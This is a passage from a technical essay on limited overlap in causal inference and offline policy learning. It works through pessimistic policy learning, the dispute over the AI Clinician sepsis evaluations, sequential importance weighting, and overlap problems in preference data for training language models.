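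A penalty of two standard errors is smaller than the proof requires. The chance that all twenty estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth is only 39 per cent, so the penalty has to be about three standard errors to cover all of them with 95 per cent probability. For a large class of policies, the required penalty grows with the complexity of the class.

Jin and colleagues prove that regret shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n if the propensities of the best policy's treatments stay above a fixed level. They show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets.

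The method also suits records from systems that learn as they go. A website that tests several adverts may gradually stop showing the ones that attract few clicks, so their propensities shrink towards zero. This violates strict overlap but does not harm pessimistic learning, as long as the website keeps showing each kind of visitor the advert that works best for them.

However, the method requires known propensities. If the analyst estimates them, an error could make the penalty too small. For example, if a treatment's true propensity is 0.01 but the fitted model gives 0.05, each record of that treatment gets a weight of 20 instead of 100, and the policy looks better supported than it is. Jin and colleagues accept that when the propensities are unknown, the usual overlap requirement is essential for controlling the error in estimating them.

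In Dane County the propensities are known exactly, but pessimistic policy learning could only keep the existing flag. Any other rule would give some people a recommendation that nobody like them had received, and without an assumption about outcomes, the error in estimating that rule's results has no useful bound. If the best rule differs from the old one, its penalty is so large that the method's guarantee is useless.

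### The bias towards the old rule

A cautious learner can keep a bad rule because nobody has tried the alternative. Suppose one of the twenty poorly supported policies is really worth 0.70 instead of 0.50. A learner that picks the highest estimate chooses that policy about 55 per cent of the time. A cautious learner, which first subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, chooses it only about 21 per cent of the time and usually picks the policy worth 0.60. The cautious learner's choices are still worth slightly more on average, because the other learner often picks a policy worth 0.50.

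Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method has "a strong bias toward the status quo", and say that failing to find strong evidence for change does not make the existing rule desirable. They defend the bias for decisions with serious consequences, where they think policymakers should be able to limit the chance of making things worse, especially if they cannot randomise. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, take a similar position on high-risk settings and adopt a new policy only if it beats the existing one with at least a chosen probability. In the appendix simulation, the cautious policies improved on the old rule on average at every setting, but they never matched the best policy, however many records there were. Avoiding harm was easier there because the true outcomes were much smoother than the method assumed.

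This defence is strongest when the old rule is known to work tolerably well. The old rule is a natural fallback because it is the only one whose value the records show without further assumptions, but that value may be low. Pessimistic policy learning is instead biased towards policies that the records cover well, which include many besides the old rule if past decisions were partly random.

Other criteria give more weight to missed improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. Suppose the recovery rate with the drug at the invented hospital can change by up to 20 points per level. At level 4, 70 per cent recover without the drug and between 60 and 100 per cent would recover with it. Under the worst-case criterion, the hospital withholds the drug, because recovery with it could be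 as low as 60 per cent. Under minimax regret, the hospital gives the drug, because giving it could lower recovery by at most 10 points, while withholding it could miss a gain of up to 30. Ben-Michael and colleagues also mention putting probabilities on the possible outcome functions, so that an extreme but unlikely case does not determine the policy. Either approach could change the old rule more often, and would more often make it worse.

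None of these criteria adds evidence about the untried recommendation, and a county that keeps its old formula will keep collecting records without overlap. Randomising the flag for people close to the threshold would create some overlap. Where that is impossible, Ben-Michael and colleagues expect their method to be more informative if different groups already face different cut-offs, as can happen with school enrolment, loans and income limits for social programmes. A family just above one group's income limit could then be compared with similar families in another group who received the benefit, although the analyst would still have to assume something about how the groups differ.

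## The AI Clinician for sepsis: overlap over a sequence of decisions

The Dane County formula makes one set of recommendations per case. In intensive care, doctors adjust a patient's treatment every few hours, and each decision depends on how the patient responded to the last. To evaluate a new rule for the whole stay, an analyst needs patients whose treatment happened to match it at every step. There may be hardly any such patients, even if doctors often agree with the rule at each step.

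### How the system learned

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but nobody is sure of the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning sequences of decisions, to look for better doses in hospital records. They called their system the AI Clinician.

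The records covered 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. They described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar values into 750 states. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, including zero, which gave 25 combinations.

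Komorowski and colleagues used 80 per cent of the admissions to count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination of doses. These counts formed a simulated intensive care unit. The learning algorithm received a reward of 100 if a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty of 100 if the patient died. It started with a random policy, calculated the long-run value of every combination in every state, switched to the best one in each state, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. To avoid recommending treatments that doctors almost never gave, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

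The researchers repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and used the remaining admissions to choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They tested it on a second database of 79,073 admissions at 128 American hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the system recommended them 30 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

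The estimate implies that changing the doses of two common treatments would have more than halved deaths, although Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. A policy under which a share m of patients die has a value of 100 − 200m, before a small discount for later outcomes, so a value of 84.5 means that about 8 per cent die, or fewer once the discount is included. In the second database, 16.4 per cent of patients died in hospital.

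### Weights that multiply

Komorowski and colleagues estimated these values with a form of inverse propensity weighting. Over a sequence of decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

W = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t, aₜ is the treatment given, π is the new policy and b is the doctors' behaviour policy. If the new policy recommends only one treatment in each state, the weight becomes zero as soon as the doctor gives a different one.

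Suppose doctors have a 50% chance of matching the new policy at each of ten steps, independently of what they did before. The chance that they match it at all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about ten have any weight, and each represents 1,024 people. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would match at every step for other lengths of stay and rates of agreement.

| Agreement at each step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps (72 hours) |
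|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 180 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,501 |

Strict overlap at each step gives little protection against very large weights over a sequence of decisions. If every treatment has a propensity of at least 0.1, the weight for a single decision cannot exceed 10, but the product of the weights over ten steps can reach 10 billion.

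For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues softened the learned policy so that it chose the recommended treatment 99 per cent of the time and another treatment 1 per cent. This gives every patient some weight, but usually very little. In the ten-step example, if the doctors and the softened policy both spread their other choices evenly over the remaining 24 combinations, the effective sample size rises only from about 10 to 12.

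Long stays are also much less likely to match than short ones. Suppose 2,000 patients stay for 3 steps and 2,000 stay for 13, and doctors again match the policy half the time. About 250 of the short stays match throughout, but on average only 0.24 of the long ones do. In more than three-quarters of such samples, no long stay matches, so the estimate describes only patients who left or died early. When one long stay does match, its weight is 8,192, about 80 per cent of the total.

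### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem on sepsis records from the same Boston database. Their paper came out a few months before the AI Clinician paper and shares three authors with it. They tested similar policies, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations, but not the AI Clinician itself.

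They split 19,275 patients into training and test sets 50 times and learned a policy from each training set. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment for the patient's state matched the actual treatment at every step for only 167 test patients.

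With so few patients, the answer depended on the estimator. Ordinary weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The direct method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and unusually short stays. A doubly robust estimator with normalised weights suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors' decisions. With normalised weighting and no outcome model, that advantage disappeared, and the best policy seemed to be never to treat anyone. Never treating seemed best because its estimate relied only on patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with.

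The learned policy also depended on how the algorithm grouped patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues learned policies with 100 states and changed only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26 per cent of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give 4 per cent agreement. Komorowski and colleagues ran a related check on the AI Clinician, keeping its policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of cases.

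Gottesman and colleagues also cast doubt on a simpler kind of evidence, the finding that patients do best when their doses match the recommended ones. Mortality rose as doses moved further from the recommendations of their own learned policy, but it also rose with distance from a policy of choosing doses at random and from a policy of giving no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and are more likely to die, so patients whose doses are close to those of any policy that mostly recommends small doses are bound to have low mortality.

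The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which made little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data showed that aggressive treatment was often followed by death but contained almost no evidence about minimal treatment. Gottesman and colleagues advise analysts to consider only treatments with enough data, to stay close to what doctors already do, and to check the distribution of the weights before trusting an estimate. They also suggest policies that offer the doctor several options in each state, because more of the recorded patients would then count toward the estimate.

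### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argue that the evaluation leaves out difficult cases. If a patient dies despite standard treatment, the death always counts against the doctors, but it counts against the new policy only if that policy would have given similar doses. Weighting should correct for this by giving more weight to equally ill patients whose treatment matched, but it cannot do so if there are no such patients.

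Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system from its published description, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The best learned policy again appeared to beat the doctors. But for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours, it recommended no treatment. They blame this partly on the rewards, which depended only on survival, not on blood pressure. They also criticise the original system's four-hour steps. In four hours, a patient's blood pressure can fall and then recover after a vasopressor, so the record may show a drug given to someone with normal blood pressure.

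In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a much smaller and sicker group, and that one patient was weak evidence. They defended using survival as the reward, arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce survival. They agreed that the value of the no-drug policy came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same was true of the AI Clinician, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

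This shows that the AI Clinician was not simply recommending inaction, but it doesn't establish that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. To find out, an analyst would have to check which patients received the most weight in the evaluation. The second database doesn't answer this either, because Komorowski and colleagues used the same weighting method to evaluate the policy there.

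They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. A propensity of 5 per cent may be enough for a single decision if there are many records, but if it is 5 per cent at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy throughout. In another check, the simulated intensive care unit predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent under the doctors' policy, almost exactly the actual 22.5 per cent. But this check tests the model on the treatments that doctors usually gave, where it has the most data, while the new policy depends on how well the model predicts the effects of the other treatments.

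Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing. Later studies examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescriptions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians received safe and unsafe AI advice about six simulated patients with sepsis. In October 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* compared critical care physicians' choices with experts' ratings of the possible treatments. Such studies can show whether advice changes decisions, but not whether it saves lives. According to a May 2026 review, *Artificial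 Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment for sepsis was still retrospective.

### Why value learning favours untried treatments

The problems so far concern evaluation, but limited overlap also affects how the policy is learned. Reinforcement learning often works with a value Q(s, a) for each treatment a in each state s. For the best policy, these values satisfy

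Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm estimates the value of a treatment by assuming that the patient will get the best available treatment afterwards. It takes the treatment with the highest estimated value as the best, so it tends to select treatments with little data whose values were overestimated by chance, as in the earlier choice among twenty policies.

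Suppose that in one state, a common treatment has 200 records and a survival rate of 60 per cent. Five rare treatments have five records each, and a true survival rate of 50 per cent. For each rare treatment, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least four of the five patients survived, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one rare treatment appears to have a survival rate of 80 per cent or more. When this happens, the learner recommends a worse treatment. It also overestimates the value of the state, which makes every treatment that leads to this state look better than it is.

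These errors can build up over a long stay. If taking the maximum adds 2 points to the estimated value at each step, and γ is 0.99 as in the AI Clinician, the estimate ten steps before the end is about 19 points too high. Excluding transitions with fewer than five records removes the most extreme cases but would not help in this example.

Later systems for sepsis mostly replaced the fixed states with continuous measurements. A neural network can then estimate a value for every treatment for every patient, including treatments that no similar patient ever received. The values for those treatments are extrapolations, like the outcome models' predictions in the job-training example. Offline reinforcement learning uses only fixed records, so the system can't try an overvalued treatment and correct its estimate from the result.

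Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 by constraining the policy. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, place their work among several approaches that treat unfamiliar actions with caution. Some constrain the policy to stay close to the actions in the records, and some use imitation objectives that reward it for copying them. Others lower the estimated values of poorly supported actions or subtract a penalty for uncertainty, much like pessimistic policy learning for single decisions. All of these make the policy less likely to choose an untried treatment because its value was overestimated.

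Such caution also has a drawback. Ni and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, training should not reduce the probability of unfamiliar actions almost to zero, because some may be good and the policy may never try them again. They want the policy to keep a memory of what happens, explore uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. Exploration is easier to defend where a failed attempt does little damage. In intensive care, it would mean giving a patient a treatment whose effects the records don't show.

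Learning a policy cautiously also doesn't guarantee that it can be evaluated reliably. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, the policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment was as cautious as a fixed policy could be, but it matched only 167 of 3,855 patients.

### Checking balance at every step

When studying a single decision, analysts often compare the weighted averages of patients' covariates to check whether weighting has made the treated and untreated groups alike. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (July 2026), Spear, Pope and Sebire extended this check to sequences of decisions. They applied it to the sepsis problem because many studies had used the same records and the same definitions of treatments and outcomes.

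Spear and colleagues fitted their own propensity models because the recent studies they looked at had not done so. At each step, they grouped patients who had received exactly the same sequence of treatments so far and compared the groups' weighted covariate averages. They divided each difference by its estimated standard error and treated a result below 0.25 as acceptable balance. They also checked whether weighting brought the groups closer together.

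The typical covariate did not meet the 0.25 standard. On the test data, weighting improved balance only for the first two steps, or eight hours. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels and ignored vasopressors, the improvement lasted four steps. They also repeated the analysis on shortened stays, with the following results on the test data.

| Longest stay included | Steps with better balance, all 25 combinations | Steps with better balance, fluids only |
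|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |
| 18 steps | 2 | 4 |

The groups quickly become too small to compare. With 25 combinations at each step, there are 15,625 possible sequences after three steps, almost as many as the 17,083 admissions used for the AI Clinician. In later steps, some weights were so large that the computer could not store their variance.

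Clipping and normalising the weights made the balance look better at every step, but Spear and colleagues show that this is misleading, because both methods hide the problem the check is meant to find. After enough steps, every weight is above the limit, so clipping makes them all equal and the comparison is the same as with no weighting. Normalising has a similar effect when only a few patients remain in each group. In a group of one, the patient's weight cancels out.

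Spear and colleagues offer two interpretations. The propensity models may be wrong or important confounders may be missing, in which case the published sepsis policies could be biased, or the check may be too noisy to be useful over long sequences. They conclude that, either way, the existing studies have not shown their results to be statistically robust. Some of their evidence supports the second interpretation. When they cut the training data to the size of the test set, balance improved for only as many steps as on the test data, which suggests that the worse test result came from having fewer patients.

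The check itself also has a problem, because treatments change the covariates at later steps. Patients who received different treatments should therefore differ afterwards even if the propensities are exactly right. For example, patients given a vasopressor in the first four hours should tend to have higher blood pressure in the next four than they would have had without it. The derivation by Spear and colleagues assumes that the weights remove all such differences, which is true only before the first treatment takes effect. Comparing patients with the same history up to a given step, but different treatments at that step, would avoid this problem.

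Passing the check would not rule out hidden confounding either. If the propensities are correct given the recorded covariates, weighting balances those covariates at the first step even if doctors also relied on something unrecorded. The study is a good reason to doubt that weighting works over 18 steps of sepsis treatment, but we cannot use it to work out how biased any particular policy is.

### Replacing the product with a ratio of states

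One way to avoid multiplying weights is to compare how often each policy leads to a given state. Suppose a patient's first treatment differed from the new policy's recommendation, but four hours later the patient is in a state that the new policy also often reaches. If the state contains everything relevant about the patient's history, what happens next is still informative. The product of weights would discard this patient, but a ratio of states keeps them. The weight at each step becomes

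ω(s) × π(a | s) / b(a | s), where ω(s) = p_new(s) / p_old(s)

Here p_new(s) and p_old(s) are the shares of time spent in state s under the new and old policies. This weight contains two ratios regardless of the sequence's length, much like the combined weight for a new policy and a new population.

Earlier guarantees for doubly robust estimators of this kind required ω(s) to stay below a fixed limit. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, point out that this condition fails even in simple systems, such as a queue with no maximum length. Suppose that under the old policy, each queue length is 0.5 times as common as the length one shorter. If the new policy brings in more people and raises this factor to 0.6, the ratio ω grows by 20 per cent with each extra person in the queue, so it has no upper limit. However, very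 long queues are rare enough under the old policy that the average of ω² is still finite. If the new policy raised the factor to 0.8 instead, that average would be infinite.

Mehrabi and Wager assume only that large values of ω are sufficiently rare:

P(ω(s) ≥ x) ≤ C / x^(1+δ)

The probability refers to states under the old policy, C is a constant, and a larger δ means better overlap. Their estimator cuts off ω at a limit that rises with the number of recorded steps, T. Unlike clipping at a fixed level, this introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grow. If δ is above 1, the estimator's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, provided the estimates of ω and of the values are accurate enough. If δ is below 1, the error shrinks at the rate T^(−δ/(1+δ)). At δ = 0.5, this gives T^(−1/3), the same slow rate as for a weighted mean when very small propensities are common.

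They also show that δ depends on how different the policies are and how quickly the influence of past states fades. Suppose the new policy never chooses an action more than twice as often as the old one, and the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/t₀) at each step. With t₀ = 1, the usual rate holds, and halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. With t₀ = 5, it takes about 22 times as many. No method can improve on the worst-case rate under these assumptions. A small change to the policy can therefore lead to poor overlap if its effects last long enough to take the system into states that the old policy rarely reached.

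The result does not directly show that the sepsis estimates are reliable. It assumes that the old policy's probabilities are known and that one long record keeps returning to similar states. In these data, a stay in intensive care lasts at most 18 steps and ends in discharge or death. The result also assumes that the current state captures everything relevant about the past. Jeter and colleagues doubt that the AI Clinician's 750 states do this, because they record a patient's current condition but not whether it has been improving or getting worse.

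## Preference data for language models: overlap when the actions are texts

In the sepsis study, 25 dose combinations at each step gave almost as many possible three-step treatments as there were patients. A language model also makes a sequence of decisions, writing an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picking each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Developers still train these models on records of people's choices between answers, and the trained models then write answers that nobody has judged.

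### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a person who sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. Developers usually assume that each answer has a reward r(x, y), and that

P(the person picks y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the answer with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 88 per cent if they differ by 2. The developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They can learn only differences in reward from these choices, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

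The reward model then scores new answers while the developers train the language model. They look for the policy π with the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over answers that the language model writes itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets the price of moving. According to Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the best policy is

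π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. The language model can therefore write answers that hardly occurred in the records, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. If the reward model overrates some of these answers, the language model learns to write them.

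### Texts as treatments

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe learning from preference data as a problem of predicting potential outcomes. The treatment is the prompt and the two answers, and the outcome is the person's choice. Each person has a potential choice for every prompt and pair of answers they could have seen, but the records contain only their choices for the ones they did see. The covariates describe the person, for example their expertise or what they want from the model.

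Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about specialist topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them more than other people would. A reward model with no information about expertise may overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon. Assigning prompts to people at random would prevent this.

Overlap would require every prompt and pair of answers to have some chance of being shown to every kind of person. There are so many possible texts that almost none appear in the data, and most of those that do appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace overlap in texts with overlap in features. A feature can describe the prompt (such as its topic), the answer (such as its length), or both (such as whether the answer follows the instructions). Feature-level overlap requires every combination of prompt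 features and features of the two answers to have some chance of appearing. An analyst can then predict the choice between two new answers from recorded pairs with the same features.

This substitute needs a further assumption, called latent sufficiency, that the features capture everything about the texts that affects people's rewards. If people care about politeness and the features leave it out, two answers with identical features can have different rewards, and averaging over recorded pairs gives the wrong prediction.

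Prompt features matter even though both answers share a prompt. People may want a summary to be shorter than a story, so the same change in length can improve a story but make a summary worse. A model that didn't include the type of task would average these two effects.

Overlap in features is easier to achieve than overlap in whole texts, but it is still hard because some combinations of features are rare. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, and questions about work rarely get informal replies. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of answer and about a million kinds of pair, and overlap gets harder to maintain as the number of features grows, as D'Amour and colleagues showed for covariates. The reward model also has to learn the features from the data. If good answers in the data tend to be long, it may learn to reward length.

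### Truthful answers that ignore the instructions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features nearly always go together. They used the truthfulness and instruction-following scores from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers scored for several qualities. They calculated the preferences with a formula instead of asking people. An answer's reward was a quarter of its truthfulness score plus three-quarters of its instruction-following score, and the answer with the higher reward was preferred. They trained the reward model on the texts and these preferences, but not on the scores.

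They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. The sets differed in the correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on reversed pairs, where the more truthful answer was always worse at following instructions (a correlation of −0.8).

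| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed pairs | Conflicting pairs in training (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column comes from the paper's formula for normally distributed scores, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula gives the share of pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. The model can learn how to weigh truthfulness against instruction-following only from these pairs, because an answer that is better on both is preferred whatever the weights. At a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of the 15,000 pairs are of this kind.

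Even without any correlation in training, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower on reversed pairs, because the two qualities partly cancel in such pairs and the rewards are closer together. The gap grew to 9.8 points as the correlation rose to 0.9, and this 5-point increase measures the effect of limited overlap better than the full gap does. An ordinary test on pairs like the training data would have missed most of the damage, since accuracy there fell by only 1.7 points.

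The correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. A developer who used the full dataset would therefore be close to the conditions in the third row, where the model judged 59.7 per cent of reversed pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. None of the four training sets violated overlap outright, so a large enough dataset could in principle correct the errors.

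### When people's aims determine their prompts

A second experiment removed overlap completely. In one part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset, people mostly asked for assistance and judged the answers for helpfulness. In another, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged the answers for harmlessness. The original data therefore contain judgements on only one of these two criteria for any given prompt.

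Siththaranjan and colleagues had filled this gap in 2024 with synthetic labels. The experiment used labels from the original dataset for matched cases, where the objective fits the type of prompt, and only synthetic labels for mismatched cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew training sets of 30,000 cases and varied the share of matched cases from 50 to 100 per cent.

The study compared three reward models, each of which received the person's objective along with the texts. The basic model treats the objective as one more input. The two-headed model turns the prompt and answer into an internal summary, then applies a separate scoring network for each objective. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the objective from the summary. Training adjusts the summary so that it still predicts people's choices but makes the objective harder to predict, which should remove information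 about the prompt's type that is only correlated with the objective.

| Matched cases in training | Basic, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

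When the objective fully determined the type of prompt, all three models scored below 55 per cent on mismatched cases. The adversarial model scored lowest on these, although its score on matched cases tied with its own result at 90 per cent for the highest. Hiding the prompt's type from the scoring networks provided no evidence about how someone who wants harmless answers would judge an ordinary request.

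The adversarial model made better use of limited overlap than the basic model, as long as there was some. With 3,000 mismatched cases among the 30,000, its accuracy on such cases rose by 5.4 points, more than half of the gain it got from 15,000. The basic model gained only 1.0 point from the same 3,000. The adversarial design could do harm elsewhere, because people's preferences sometimes depend on the type of prompt, as with requests for summaries and stories, and its summary would then lose useful information.

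Training sets with more mismatched cases also contain more synthetic labels, and the test on mismatched cases uses labels from the same source. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how that source labels texts rather than how people with the other objective would choose. The experiment also gave the models each person's objective, which a company collecting clicks from its users would rarely know.

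Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model have limited benefit, and that developers should change how they collect preferences. They suggest asking people to explain their choices, and generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. For example, asking people to choose between a short complete answer and a long complete one would show how much they value brevity, which is hard to learn from the usual data.

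### Choosing a kind of text

Feature-level overlap also suggests a way to learn a policy. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) group texts into a few kinds, learn which kind works best in each context, and let the old system write the text. Their method, PolicyLift, learns from records that each contain a context, a single text and its outcome, such as an article, its headline and the number of readers who clicked. It does not need data on choices between pairs of texts.

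Suppose a news site's old system writes three kinds of headline for health articles (the numbers are invented).

| Kind of headline | Share of headlines | Readers who click |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 60% | 4% |
| Question | 38% | 5% |
| Direct address to the reader | 2% | 9% |

The average click rate is about 4.5 per cent. In practice nobody labels the texts by kind, so PolicyLift first has to learn the kinds. A neural network assigns each recorded text to one of a small number of codes (eight in the experiments). Training favours codes that help predict the outcome, because a policy that chooses among codes can beat the old system only if the codes carry information about what works. It also penalises codes that are rare overall and codes that the old system used mainly in certain contexts.

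The last penalty relies on Bayes' rule, which links propensities to density ratios. If a code appears in the same mix of contexts as the records as a whole, its propensity is the same in every context. But if question headlines appear almost only on celebrity news, an outcome model has to extrapolate to predict how they would do on health articles.

PolicyLift next fits a model of the average outcome for each context and code. It then chooses the code with the best predicted outcome among those whose estimated propensity is at least a threshold τ, set to 0.03 in the experiments. At the news site, this rules out direct address, which has a propensity of 0.02, so the policy chooses questions and the click rate rises to 5 per cent. The rule gives up a possible 9 per cent because that figure is based on few headlines.

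To produce a headline, PolicyLift samples headlines from the old system until one is a question. This takes about 2.6 attempts on average (1/0.38), and the threshold keeps the average below 34 for any permitted code. The click rate of 5 per cent still applies because the new questions come from the same source as the recorded ones. A different language model might write questions that readers like less. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that with unlimited attempts, the deployed policy has exactly the same value as the policy over codes.

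In practice they limit the number of attempts, to 20 in one experiment, and then accept whatever the old system writes next. A code with a propensity of 0.03 fails to appear in 20 attempts 54 per cent of the time, so a policy that often chose such codes would behave much like the old system.

### A bound on the extrapolation error

The outcome model for a code learns from contexts where the old system used that code, but the policy may apply it anywhere. Schweisthal and colleagues limit the resulting error in the policy's estimated value. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

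√(Σ_c E_c[e_c(x)²] + λ Σ_c D_c) + B √(2 log(2N/δ)/n)

Here e_c(x) is the outcome model's error for code c, and E_c averages over the contexts where the old system used that code. D_c is the distance between those contexts and all contexts. Outcomes lie between −B and B, N is the number of policies considered, and n is the number of records. The first penalty in the square root covers ordinary prediction error, and the second covers extrapolation.

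The second penalty rests on the assumption that, for each code, the average squared error over all contexts exceeds the average over contexts where the code was used by at most λ × D_c. This assumption plays the same role as the limits on how quickly outcomes could change in Dane County. The records cannot confirm λ in contexts where a code never appears.

The formula shows why the codes should be balanced across contexts, but it is too loose to certify a policy. With 10,000 records, 1,000 policies, outcomes between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.05. If the model's typical error is 0.1 for each of eight codes, the first term is 0.28 even when the codes are perfectly balanced. A larger dataset reduces that term only if the outcome model improves.

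### Headlines and film descriptions

Schweisthal and colleagues tested PolicyLift on invented numerical data, on headlines and on sentences about films. For the headlines, they had a language model write headlines for real article excerpts, but calculated the outcomes from a fixed ranking of headline strategies. They also gave the learner noisy signals of each headline's strategy. For the films, a language model had written one sentence for each combination of 500 films and 100 prompts, and a simulator trained on real users' ratings supplied the outcomes.

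The table shows the average improvement over the old system across five runs. The scales differ between columns.

| Codes | Numerical data | Headlines | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLift | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.133 |
| Without the two overlap penalties | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.150 |
| Clusters of similar actions | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

On the film sentences, the value rose from 0.103 to 0.236. A method that also used information about which prompt produced each sentence reached 0.227, and another reached 0.268 but varied far more between runs. The overlap penalties did not raise the average improvement here, but they reduced its standard error from 0.028 to 0.003.

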